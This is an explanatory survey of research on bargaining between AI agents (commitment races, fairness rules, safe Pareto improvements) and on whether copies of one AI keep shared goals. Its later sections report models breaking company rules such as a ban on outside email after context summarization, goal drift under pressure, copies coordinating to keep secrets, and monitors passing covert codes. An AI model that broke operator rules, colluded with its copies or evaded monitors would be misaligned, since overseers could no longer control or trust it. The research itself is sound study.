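Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that powerful AIs could have a strong incentive to do that. He considered agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face their options. He called them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, even if the other side made the threat out of pure malice. He also called them bullies because they threaten others whenever they expect the others to give in and not retaliate.

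Reputation usually keeps this behaviour in check. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so even a child who thinks only about consequences has a reason to refuse. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation counts for little, an agent that commits first can largely control what the others do. If two agents are dividing a pie, for instance, the first to commit can take most of it.

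Each agent therefore gains by committing early, although as a group they would do better to learn about the world and each other before committing. An agent that keeps learning may discover that another has already committed, and then it will give in. Kokotajlo concluded that such agents would commit much too early, when they still know too little to choose their commitments well.

By "first" he meant that a rival learns of or predicts an agent's commitment before making its own, whatever the order by the clock. Suppose A commits on Monday and B on Friday. If B hasn't heard about A's commitment by Friday, the two clash just as if they had committed at the same moment. B could also lose the race before A has done anything, if B studies A's design and works out what A is going to commit to. An AI can therefore lose bargaining power by thinking carefully about a rival. This is awkward for those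 who expect AIs to cooperate by reading each other's code, because an AI that reads its rival's code to check whether the rival can be trusted may also discover a threat.

One of three objections Kokotajlo answered was that AIs wouldn't be so stupid, since even a human can see the crash coming and think of a better commitment. He replied that AIs face pressure to commit early, before they have become that wise. They would weigh this pressure against the value of further thought, but it would still push them to act too soon.

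Another objection was that people today rarely make devastating threats or fight costly wars. Kokotajlo thought AIs might differ from people. A person who decides to seek revenge for life can't be sure of following through, but an AI might only have to change its code to make sure it did. Other AIs would also find its commitments easier to believe. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human, and reputation may restrain them less. He added that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no government can stop them.

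The last objection was that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for haste, and so be too foolish to hurt anybody. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but didn't want to count on it.

Kokotajlo's reply about human society is only partly convincing. An AI that can bind itself by changing its code can commit to a coin toss as easily as to a threat, so the same ability makes both conflict and peaceful settlement easier. The advantage of moving first pushes agents towards threats, and that advantage depends on the other side being willing to give in. Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held, though by September 2020 he had come to think the problem was among the most important to work on.

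### Two fair splits that add up to too much

AIs could also end up at war by trying to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory and then change themselves so that they resist and heavily punish anybody who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, neither can back down.

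To compare the two rules, suppose A and B have to divide a resource, and both get nothing if they can't agree. A values a share x at x, and B values the remainder at √(1 − x). B cares more about its first units than its last, so half of the resource is worth about 0.71 to B and 0.5 to A.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should maximise the product of their gains, which here is

x·√(1 − x)

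The product is largest when x is 2/3, so A gets 0.667 of the resource and B gets 0.333.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Both A and B would get a value of 1 from the whole resource, so the rule requires

x = √(1 − x)

which gives A 0.618 and B 0.382.

If A has bound itself to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A demands 0.667 and B demands 0.382. Their demands total 1.049, about 5% more than is available, so they fight. If the fight leaves both with nothing, A has given up a share worth at least 0.618 to it to avoid losing 0.049, and B has given up one worth at least 0.577 to avoid losing 0.041. If each had instead adopted the rule that favours the other, about 5% would have been left over.

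Greater intelligence wouldn't help AI agents determine which rule for a fair split is correct. Under Nash's rule, removing options nobody would have chosen never changes the split. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule never gives a party less because its own opportunities have improved. Both properties sound reasonable, but no rule that meets a few other basic conditions can have both. Two superintelligences could understand all the mathematics and still prefer different rules, and each could sincerely regard the other's demand as an attempt to cheat it.

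If the two AIs had met before committing, they could easily have settled this by tossing a coin between their rules or splitting the difference. The example works only if both fix their rules without knowing about each other, and so rigidly that a 5% excess counts as bullying.

### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied a version of this problem with agents that learned by trial and error. They had in mind two companies that train AI negotiators separately and then let them interact. They called it normative disagreement when separately trained agents follow inconsistent rules for choosing among outcomes that would benefit both.

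One of their games shows how easily this can happen. Two players each choose B or S, for Bach or Stravinsky, and get nothing unless they choose the same:

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An impartial player could defend any of three solutions. The largest total is 5, which the players get if both choose B. If the aim is for the worse-off player to do as well as possible, both should choose S, because each then gets 2. Under Nash's rule, they would toss a fair coin to decide between these two outcomes. Their expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, and the product of 4.5 is higher than the 4 that either outcome gives on its own.

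If two players could get either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial rule would choose 1 and 11. Ideas of fairness therefore rule out the most extreme demands, but they can leave several reasonable demands that conflict.

Stastny and colleagues tested learning methods known to produce cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma. With one method, an agent takes into account how its opponent is learning. With another, it learns to cooperate according to a chosen rule of fairness and punishes a partner that breaks that rule. The agents played several games, including repeated rounds of the one above, in which nobody can gain by cheating because a mismatch gives both players nothing. The methods still failed to produce cooperation in games where the agents could disagree about what was fair.

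The researchers then built agents that could follow more than one rule, depending on how their partner behaved. These agents cooperated significantly more, but a partner that knows an agent will accept any reasonable rule can insist on the one it likes best. An agent that insists on its own rule is harder to exploit, but it fails to cooperate with any partner that insists on a different one. Stastny and colleagues concluded that no amount of flexibility removes this trade-off.

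The agents in these experiments were tiny by today's standards and couldn't discuss which rule to use. Language models can, so we can't use these results to estimate how often modern AIs would clash. But the trade-off between being flexible and avoiding exploitation comes from the game itself, so it would still exist if the players were much smarter.

### Agents that don't update

A common reply to Kokotajlo is that advanced AIs wouldn't be cowards, because they would follow updateless decision theory. The standard illustration of this theory is a bet on a fair coin with someone who can predict what you would do. If the coin lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they pay you $1,000 only if they predict that you would have paid on heads.

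Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks pointless, so an ordinary agent refuses. The other person predicts the refusal and pays nothing on tails, so the agent never wins anything. An agent that pays on heads expects

0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450

Before the toss, an ordinary agent would therefore like to commit to paying. An updateless agent doesn't need to, because it sticks to the plan that its original beliefs favoured, even after seeing heads.

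It deals with threats in the same way, using whichever plan for responding to them looked best at the start. If other agents can predict it, the best plan is often to refuse, because nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in.

Martín Soto, who had helped develop the theory, argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updatelessness moves the difficulty to the agent's original beliefs. In the Chicken example, two updateless drivers might each start out believing that the other has a 5% chance of committing. Each decides that the best plan is to go straight whatever it learns later, and they crash. Each acted as though it had committed at the beginning, when it knew least, without having to rush to throw out a steering wheel. Kokotajlo had made a similar point when he compared becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once.

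Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they react to it in whatever way their past selves would have wanted, so it never harms them. Soto agreed that such an agent can plan to learn things and act on them, but it still has to choose which future actions should depend on which information. In a game of Chicken, an agent that responds to what the other driver does can avoid a crash, but the other driver can exploit this by going straight. The agent can prevent this by ignoring what the other driver does, but then it may crash.

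If the agent learned everything first and decided afterwards which information to use, a rival could still exploit it in the same way, because the decision would depend on what the agent had learned. Soto argued that no rule for making this decision works for every set of starting beliefs, and that agents with different starting beliefs may choose plans that clash.

He also explained why greater intelligence might not help. As an AI improves at Go, it becomes harder for it to beat a copy of itself, though not to beat a human. Similarly, smarter AIs would find better ways to coordinate but also to trick each other out of a slightly larger share. Soto acknowledged that the ability to coordinate might grow faster. The comparison with Go overstates his case, because one Go player's win is always the other's loss, while both drivers in Chicken want to avoid the crash.

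Soto thought the optimists' scenario less than 50% likely, but his estimate covered several claims at once, including that most superintelligences would be updateless to the same high degree. In later discussion, he said that easy coordination between AIs that can affect each other directly was perhaps one of the likelier claims. He also allowed that practical fixes might almost eliminate the problem, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic. His argument is therefore a good reason not to be confident that coordination will be easy, but a weak reason to expect disaster.

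### Punishing the driver who commits

One participant in the same discussion suggested a middle course between giving in and crashing. A driver whose opponent has committed to going straight would also go straight, but only with enough probability that the opponent would have done better to cooperate. With the payoffs above, a driver who commits gets 1 − 11r if its opponent goes straight with probability r. This is less than the 0 it could have had from a coin toss when r is more than 1/11, or about 9%. A driver known to go straight 10% of the time against committed opponents would therefore deter them from committing.

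The policy also works when agents disagree about what is fair. In the example of the divided resource, suppose B thinks A deserves 0.618 and A demands 0.667. B can refuse with a probability of about 7.5%, so that A expects slightly less than 0.618 from its demand. The two would then fight about one time in thirteen instead of every time.

But the punishment deters only a driver who foresaw it. If the other driver committed without thinking about the policy, or wrongly expected an opponent who always gives in, the punishment comes too late to change anything. Going straight 10% of the time against a driver who has committed in this way gives an expected payoff of −1.9, compared with −1 for always swerving. Soto also warned that the other side may respond with a policy of punishing anyone whose notion of fairness is too far from its own.

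The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) set out a more elaborate version (ASI means artificial superintelligence). It argued that AIs would be under no time pressure, because an AI has to commit before it learns what its rival has committed to, but can put off learning that for as long as it likes. It can use the time to think hard about a demand that the other side is likely to accept. Both sides would then commit to something close to half, and they would lose little from small mismatches.

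In the post's example, both sides commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each. Each round of punishment leaves both further below their target, so they punish each other again, but by less each time, until each has 47%. They lose 6% of the pie, whereas an all-out war could have destroyed all of it.

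Under this rule, the total loss is always three times the amount by which the demands exceed the pie. The two AIs with different bargaining rules together demanded about 5% too much, so they would lose about 15%. A would keep about 57% and B about 28%, which is much better than a war. But if both sides demanded 60%, they would destroy 60% of the pie, and if both demanded two-thirds, they would destroy all of it.

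The writer assumed that superintelligences would guess each other's demands well, but had difficulty with agents that never change their demands. Such an agent is like a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. Nobody can persuade the rock, so the best response is to accept its terms. The writer argued that no intelligent agent could make itself like the rock and let everyone know before they had made their own commitments.

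Four days after publishing the post, the writer reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. An AI could add an exception to its commitments so that it gives in to a rock whose maker didn't know about the exception. This seems to have no downside, since nobody can set out to exploit it. But if AIs adopt the exception, each does best by becoming a rock early, before thinking about how others will respond, and the race starts again. The writer still thought graded punishment could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but no longer called the problem easy.

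Anthony DiGiovanni, who had developed the model of conditional disclosure with Clifton, had already disputed this kind of confidence in 2023. He argued that an AI could be very good at solving problems alone, or at ordinary collective action problems, without being good at commitment races. These races are subtle, and an AI may have had little reason to think about them before it faces one. He also thought people might make poor decisions about commitments and build those decisions into early AIs.

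The 2025 post illustrates his point. Someone who had thought about the problem enough to propose a detailed solution missed a serious flaw in it for several days. A superintelligence might find the flaw in a second, but that helps only if it looks for the flaw before it commits. DiGiovanni's argument therefore applies best to early AIs, which might be able to make binding commitments before they have learned when to avoid them.

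### Making failure cheaper

DiGiovanni's own approach is to accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and reduce the damage when it does. He set it out in April in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He starts with two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out. They could avoid the conflict by each promising to withdraw its demand if the two demands clashed. But each might keep its demand unconditional for fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

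A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever the bargain would otherwise have been. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A will demand a 50% share whatever happens. B will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device and both lose everything.

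Now suppose each adds a clause to its program that takes effect only if the other has added one too. Each makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, both try to take over without using the device. In the fight between equals described earlier, this would give each a 40% chance of getting what it wants instead of none. If A had been willing to accept 20%, the clause would have changed nothing. So neither side loses by adding the clause, and they never have to agree on what is fair. They could do better by simulating the war and honouring the result, if both could be made to accept it.

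The other main example is a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published and named it the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose an AI fears that a rival will threaten its data centres. It builds a successor that cares slightly more about some worthless object, such as a file of random digits, and responds to threats against the file exactly as it would have to threats against the data centres. The rival now does at least as well by threatening the file. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the AI and its successor lose only the file.

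Making failure less harmful can also backfire. In the Chicken example, suppose each driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will commit. A crash has a payoff of −10 for each driver, so both wait and toss a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. If padded bumpers change the crash payoff to −2, committing is worthwhile for a driver who thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. Both now commit and get −2, so the bumpers have made them worse off by changing how they bargain. For the improvement to be safe, the drivers have to behave as if the crash payoff were still −10.

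DiGiovanni describes two precise versions of this requirement. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled which of the two an AI would have to meet before others agreed to take part.

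In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose to adopt the same safe Pareto improvement. It would leave no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, the worst outcome would then be no worse than the −1 of swerving. DiGiovanni's agenda lists the conditions that still need work:

- The proof assumes that agents commit independently, without seeing or influencing each other's commitments. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need this.
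- An agent must not expect rivals who refuse to take part to bargain harder against it because it is willing to.
- Each agent must be able to verify what the other's program would have done in response to commitments that nobody made.

The last condition is especially demanding because it requires code inspection to reveal more than what a program will do in the situation at hand. The first condition excludes races in which one side announces its commitment before the other chooses, so the proof doesn't yet cover the situation that worried Kokotajlo most. Without conditions like these, the agents might also insist on different improvements and have to bargain over those. Surrogate goals have their own timing problem, since they may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

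Finding an improvement can take work too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied how hard it is to decide whether one exists. They found efficient methods for some versions of the problem and proved that others are computationally hard, meaning no known method solves every large instance quickly. The hardness results are worst-case, so they don't show that AIs would struggle in practice.

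DiGiovanni shares much of the optimists' view. He expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anybody's help. But he worries that AIs or people will accidentally rule them out first. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everybody who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests adding a narrow exception for such cases.

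### Threats between language models

Experiments have begun to test how language models respond to threats, but not yet how they behave when they can make binding commitments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each pair of models met six times in different crises, and each model also played a copy of itself once.

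On every turn, both models announced an intended action and chose their actual action without seeing the other's choice. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added occasional accidents that replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only that model had information showing that the change was accidental.

Among Payne's models, threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they announced. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. This resembles a game of Chicken in which each driver believes the other's threat and goes straight anyway. Kokotajlo's cowards, by contrast, would give in to credible threats. AIs that behaved like Payne's models would gain less from committing first, but they would crash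 more often.

A deadline changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline. A rival that had studied GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it played under a deadline, and such misjudgements make early commitments dangerous.

These experiments can't show that advanced AIs would fight each other. The models were playing the leaders of hostile states, and they may have imitated the many books and articles about nuclear crises in their training data. The games also rewarded defeating the other side, and 86% of them ended in a knockout. Payne notes that an earlier study comparing language models with national security experts found the models more aggressive, but very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. And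 21 games are too few to separate the effects of a model's character from those of the crises it faced.

The models' announcements also weren't commitments, because a model could announce one thing and do another. Testing Kokotajlo's argument would require a game in which a player can irrevocably bind itself, and can choose whether to do so immediately or learn more about its opponent first. DiGiovanni has started work on related tests, and *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how to look for models that endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. In his experience so far, which he calls anecdotal, current models reason poorly about these improvements even when he gives them plenty of background.

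## Whether copies of one AI keep the same goals

Threats, secrets and rival ideas of fairness cause trouble mainly between agents that want different things. Copies of one AI, meaning running instances of the same model, might all want the same thing. They share the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to what it reads. A company with enough hardware can run millions of copies, and if it trains the model further, it can send the new weights to all of them at once. A government can't make its officials this similar by giving them the same rulebook. So somebody who doubts that rival AIs would merge could still expect the copies of each AI to act as one agent.

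### Superorganisms and clans

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at MIRI, worked out this idea for emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. He used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He had made the same argument about intelligent software in general in a talk that January, according to the abstract in Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

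Self-sacrifice matters in this argument because deleting copies is so useful. An owner could save an emulation in its most productive state, make a copy whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would agree to the arrangement.

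Deletion would also keep the group's goals the same. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, which the owner can test by staging situations and inspecting the software. Because different experiences might later change the copies' values, each copy would consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with a fresh copy of the saved state. Shulman expected such copies to solve collective action problems among themselves without any law.

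He also expected competition to favour superorganisms. Owners would keep copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of the hardware needed to run one. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Suppose a power can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own population. People who care about their own lives would dread this. A superorganism could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace its losses, so for its members the war would be no worse than routine deletion.

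Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He took Shulman to assume that a mind's values fit into a file small enough for every part of a large system to carry easily. Hanson doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a large mind, a doubt also raised about Dai's merged utility functions. When the parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He noted that species and human organisations share values much more on small scales than on large ones, as when a firm is more united than a nation. He also made the point about perfectly matched values that puzzled Dai.

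Hanson saw another drawback to replacing copies so often. Emulations that worked at different tasks would adapt to them, and there might be no easy way to combine what they had learned in one mind. The copy that was best on average might be much worse at each task than the best specialist. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman wanted. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

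Still, Hanson conceded that copies of the same trained worker would coordinate "a bit better". His *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations in which all the copies of one human form a clan. Clan members trust each other more than they trust strangers, but they still compete. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects this society to be more conformist and communal than today's industrial ones, because most of an emulation's companions would be near-identical copies of itself or members of clans it knows well. Some copies would do one task and end after a couple of subjective hours, much like Shulman's short-lived workers.

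Hanson's comparison with species and firms seems to be a weaker reply to Shulman than it first appears, because neither a species nor a firm can return its members to a saved state. His point about the drawbacks of keeping values identical is harder to answer, because a group that resets its members often enough to do this also loses much of what they learn.

### When each copy wants things for itself

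Copies can have opposed goals from the start. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, gave the example of an agent whose goal is to gain resources. If two copies of it are in the same environment, each prefers outcomes in which it has the resources and tries to get them for itself. According to one commenter, the code contains a term like "me", so it doesn't define a utility function until you say which agent is running it.

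Suppose the two copies want the same ten computer chips, and a fight would destroy two chips and leave the other eight to a random winner. Each copy would get four chips on average by fighting and could get five by sharing equally. Like Fearon's two states, they still have to bargain, even though they run the same code. If copy 1 starts with all ten chips and copy 2 can't take them, copy 1 has no reason to share.

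Another commenter replied that this could happen only to agents that weren't very smart. When a smart agent started up, before it had any evidence of which copy it was, it would adopt a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish goals, with weights equal to its chance of being each copy. An agent equally likely to be either copy in the example expects 5 chips if the copies never fight, however they divide the chips, and 4 if they do fight, so it would rule out fighting in advance.

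Others in the discussion thought this would be hard for the agent. It might not know that it had copies, or might be unable to change its code until after it had observed its surroundings. The change might also need a different architecture.

Exact copies could perhaps cooperate without changing anything. If two of them play a prisoner's dilemma and receive identical inputs, they make the same move (unless their choices involve randomness), so neither can exploit the other. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives a copy a reason to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, while under evidential decision theory, the evidence it gives about the other copy's move also matters. Once the copies have received different inputs, their moves may differ.

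Designers could avoid this conflict by leaving "me" out of the goal. Copies have the same utility function if they all want a particular project to have as many chips as possible. Shulman noticed that an emulation might do something similar for its own reasons. If A plans to create B and C and cares about them equally, A will probably want them to care about each other equally too.

With a language model, it isn't obvious what "me" would refer to. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates, including the model, the instance that runs in a single conversation, and a persona, which is a stable character such as the helpful assistant. Copies that each identified with the model could all want resources for "me" and still have the same goal, but they would be rivals if each identified with its own instance.

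### Same weights, different histories

Copies with the same goal can still act differently, because a language model's behaviour depends on what it has read as well as on its weights. *Why Coase needs Hayek* says that models are effectively the same each time they start, but that their prompts, memories and look-ups make them diverge as they work. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami found that initially identical agents developed different behaviour, emotions and personalities by talking in groups.

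Memory can change an agent's behaviour about as much as a new written persona can. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, had 50 agents chat freely on three simulated social platforms. All ran on the same Qwen model, but each had its own persona and kept its own notes as memory. The researchers added one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and later swapped its memory with those of twenty others. When an agent received the authoritarian's memory but kept its own persona, its answers to personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian's. Swapping personas instead had a slightly smaller effect.

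Alisch and colleagues swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, then restarted the simulation, and each agent behaved as the other had from its next turn. All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian agent, so memories from a less extreme agent might have had a different effect. The agents also had no assigned goals, so the experiment can't show whether memory changes goals.

When two copies of an AI act differently, giving one everything the other has read may show whether only their behaviour has drifted or their goals have too. If the two then act alike, the difference came from their histories, and clearing those histories would remove it. If they still act differently, their weights probably differ. This distinction may not matter much to other agents, because a copy that has worked for months without having its memory cleared is as hard to rely on as one whose goals have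 changed.

Some copies will diverge because they forget different things. When an agent's history grows too long, the software that runs it replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects standing rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Seven models each did nine tasks three times. None broke the rule while they could see it. After the history was summarized, they broke it in 30% of trials, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

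The summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. In another test with company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it wrote the summary and 53% of the time when DeepSeek wrote it. So two copies with the same weights and instructions could act differently if one copy's summary kept a sentence that the other's left out.

But Chen also found that summaries had much less effect on rules that the models had learned in training. Violations of company rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms rose by only 6. This helps the case for easy coordination, since copies share whatever is in their weights. Violations of company rules also fell back to zero when the software restated the rule after each summary, which took only about 47 tokens (words or parts of words).

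### How far language model agents drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far agents depart from a goal over a long task. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

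Over 30 simulated quarters, the four models drifted a lot when their instructions only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The models barely drifted when instructed to pursue only that goal and ignore the other.

In a harder test, agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier history, though it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it should have. Agents seemed to drift mainly because they imitated their own earlier moves. A history of the same length filled with a repeated token had much less effect. Arike and colleagues call their evidence for imitation only suggestive.

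Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the portfolio test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

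When copies of an AI share work, one copy's mistakes could spread to others through its records. Menon and colleagues gave models a history of their own work towards profits, then changed their instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. If a company edited the instructions of all its copies to redirect them, new copies might follow the change while those in the middle of a task carried on as before.

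Copies of an agent can also drift from their instructions while keeping the same goals as each other. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 coding tasks in a row. In one test, the instructions put speed ahead of security, but the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the instructions at first but broke them every time by the ninth task. It showed no such drift when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The comments probably brought out a preference for security that the model had learned in training. Other copies under the same pressure would presumably drift in the same direction and still agree with each other.

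Copies of the same model sometimes get different results by chance. *Vending-Bench* tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens of work. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's context was.

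None of these experiments shows that an agent acquired a new goal of its own. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score does not distinguish. In one, the agent still has its goal in context but loses track of which object the goal is about. In the other, the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers also have no agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives.

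The weights also stayed fixed during these runs, and Arike and colleagues caution that they studied only goals given in prompts, not goals learned in training. The results are therefore good evidence that copies can come to behave differently, but weak evidence about whether their underlying goals would diverge.

### Training some copies and not others

An owner might train copies separately to get better specialists, and their weights would then differ. Suppose each specialist produces 110 at its own task, while a common version produces 100 at any task. An owner who keeps the copies identical then gives up about 9% of the possible output. *Why Coase needs Hayek* predicts more specialisation once models can keep learning as they work.

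Shulman proposed training thousands of copies in different ways, using the best ones to build the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. This would keep the copies uniform but might not preserve their goals, since a training method could raise productivity and also change values. He warned that fierce competition, which he also expected to produce superorganisms, could force emulations to adopt changes that raise productivity even at the risk of insanity or altered values.

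A company can keep separate training from making its AI's copies diverge by collecting what they have all learned, training one new version on it, and replacing every copy at once. This should be easier with language models than with brains, but the new version might be worse than the specialized copies it replaces. And if the training accidentally changes the model's goals, it changes them in every copy.

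### A thousand copies after ten periods

A simple model shows how much unity to expect. Suppose each of 1,000 copies keeps the original goal with probability 0.99 in each period, independently of the others, and never returns to it after drifting. The chance that a given copy still has the goal after ten periods is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

so about 904 copies keep it on average. The number would almost always fall between 875 and 935. The chance that all 1,000 keep it is 0.904 raised to the power of 1,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

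Even very reliable copies would often fail to stay unanimous. If each of 1,000 copies kept its goal with probability 0.9999 per period, the chance that all of them still had it after ten periods would be only 37%. A majority would last much longer, since even at 0.99 per period, it would take about 69 periods for half the copies to drift.

Independence is a strong assumption, because copies share weights, updates and often prompts. In the opposite case, one event, such as a bad update, changes every copy at once with probability 0.01 per period. A mixed case has a 0.5% chance per period of such a shared event and a separate 0.5% chance for each copy. After ten periods, the results are:

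| Cause of drift | Average share with the original goal | Chance that all 1,000 have it | Chance that a majority has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each copy | 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | Almost 100% |
| Shared by all copies | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half separate, half shared | 90% | 2 × 10⁻²² | 95% |

When goals change through shared causes, the copies are more likely to remain unanimous, but there is also a real chance that every copy loses the original goal. If a shared event gives all the copies the same new goal, they can coordinate as well as before, though their makers may no longer like what they do. When both shared and separate causes are at work, the separate causes are enough to make unanimity practically impossible.

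How much this matters depends on what the copies are trying to do. If they decide by vote, 904 out of 1,000 is plenty, but if they have to keep a secret, a single copy that talks is enough to ruin the plan. Team theory shows that even copies with the same goal can fail to coordinate if they know different things.

### Copies that check each other

A natural reply to this model is that copies could inspect each other regularly and restore any that had changed. Suppose an inspection at the end of every period catches 90% of the drifted copies and returns them to the original goal. If the causes of drift are separate, only about one copy in 1,000 still has a changed goal after each inspection. All 1,000 copies then agree about a third of the time, whereas without inspection they would almost never all agree.

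Shulman thought inspection could also enforce agreements between different superorganisms. Each would contribute copies to joint monitoring teams, which would search both territories for treaty breaches. Open-source software would protect the monitors from tampering. Their messages would be short and public so that the monitors couldn't pass on secret codes, and regular resets would erase what they had learned about the other side's defences.

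Inspections use computing power and can give wrong results. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common failure in which an agent assigned to check results rejects good ones because it puts its own task ahead of the team's. If inspectors in the example wrongly flagged 2% of sound copies, they would reset about 20 of them each period, along with about 10 that had drifted. Each reset erases some of what a copy has learned, which is the drawback Hanson pointed out.

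Inspectors that are themselves copies may also share the fault they are looking for. If a bad update has changed every copy, each will find the others normal. An inspector might even pick up a fault from the records it reads, as some of the models that took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio did, though those models were continuing the work rather than checking it. To catch a shared change, the inspectors need to compare themselves with an older version that they are sure nobody has altered.

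## Whether AI agents cooperate without being told to

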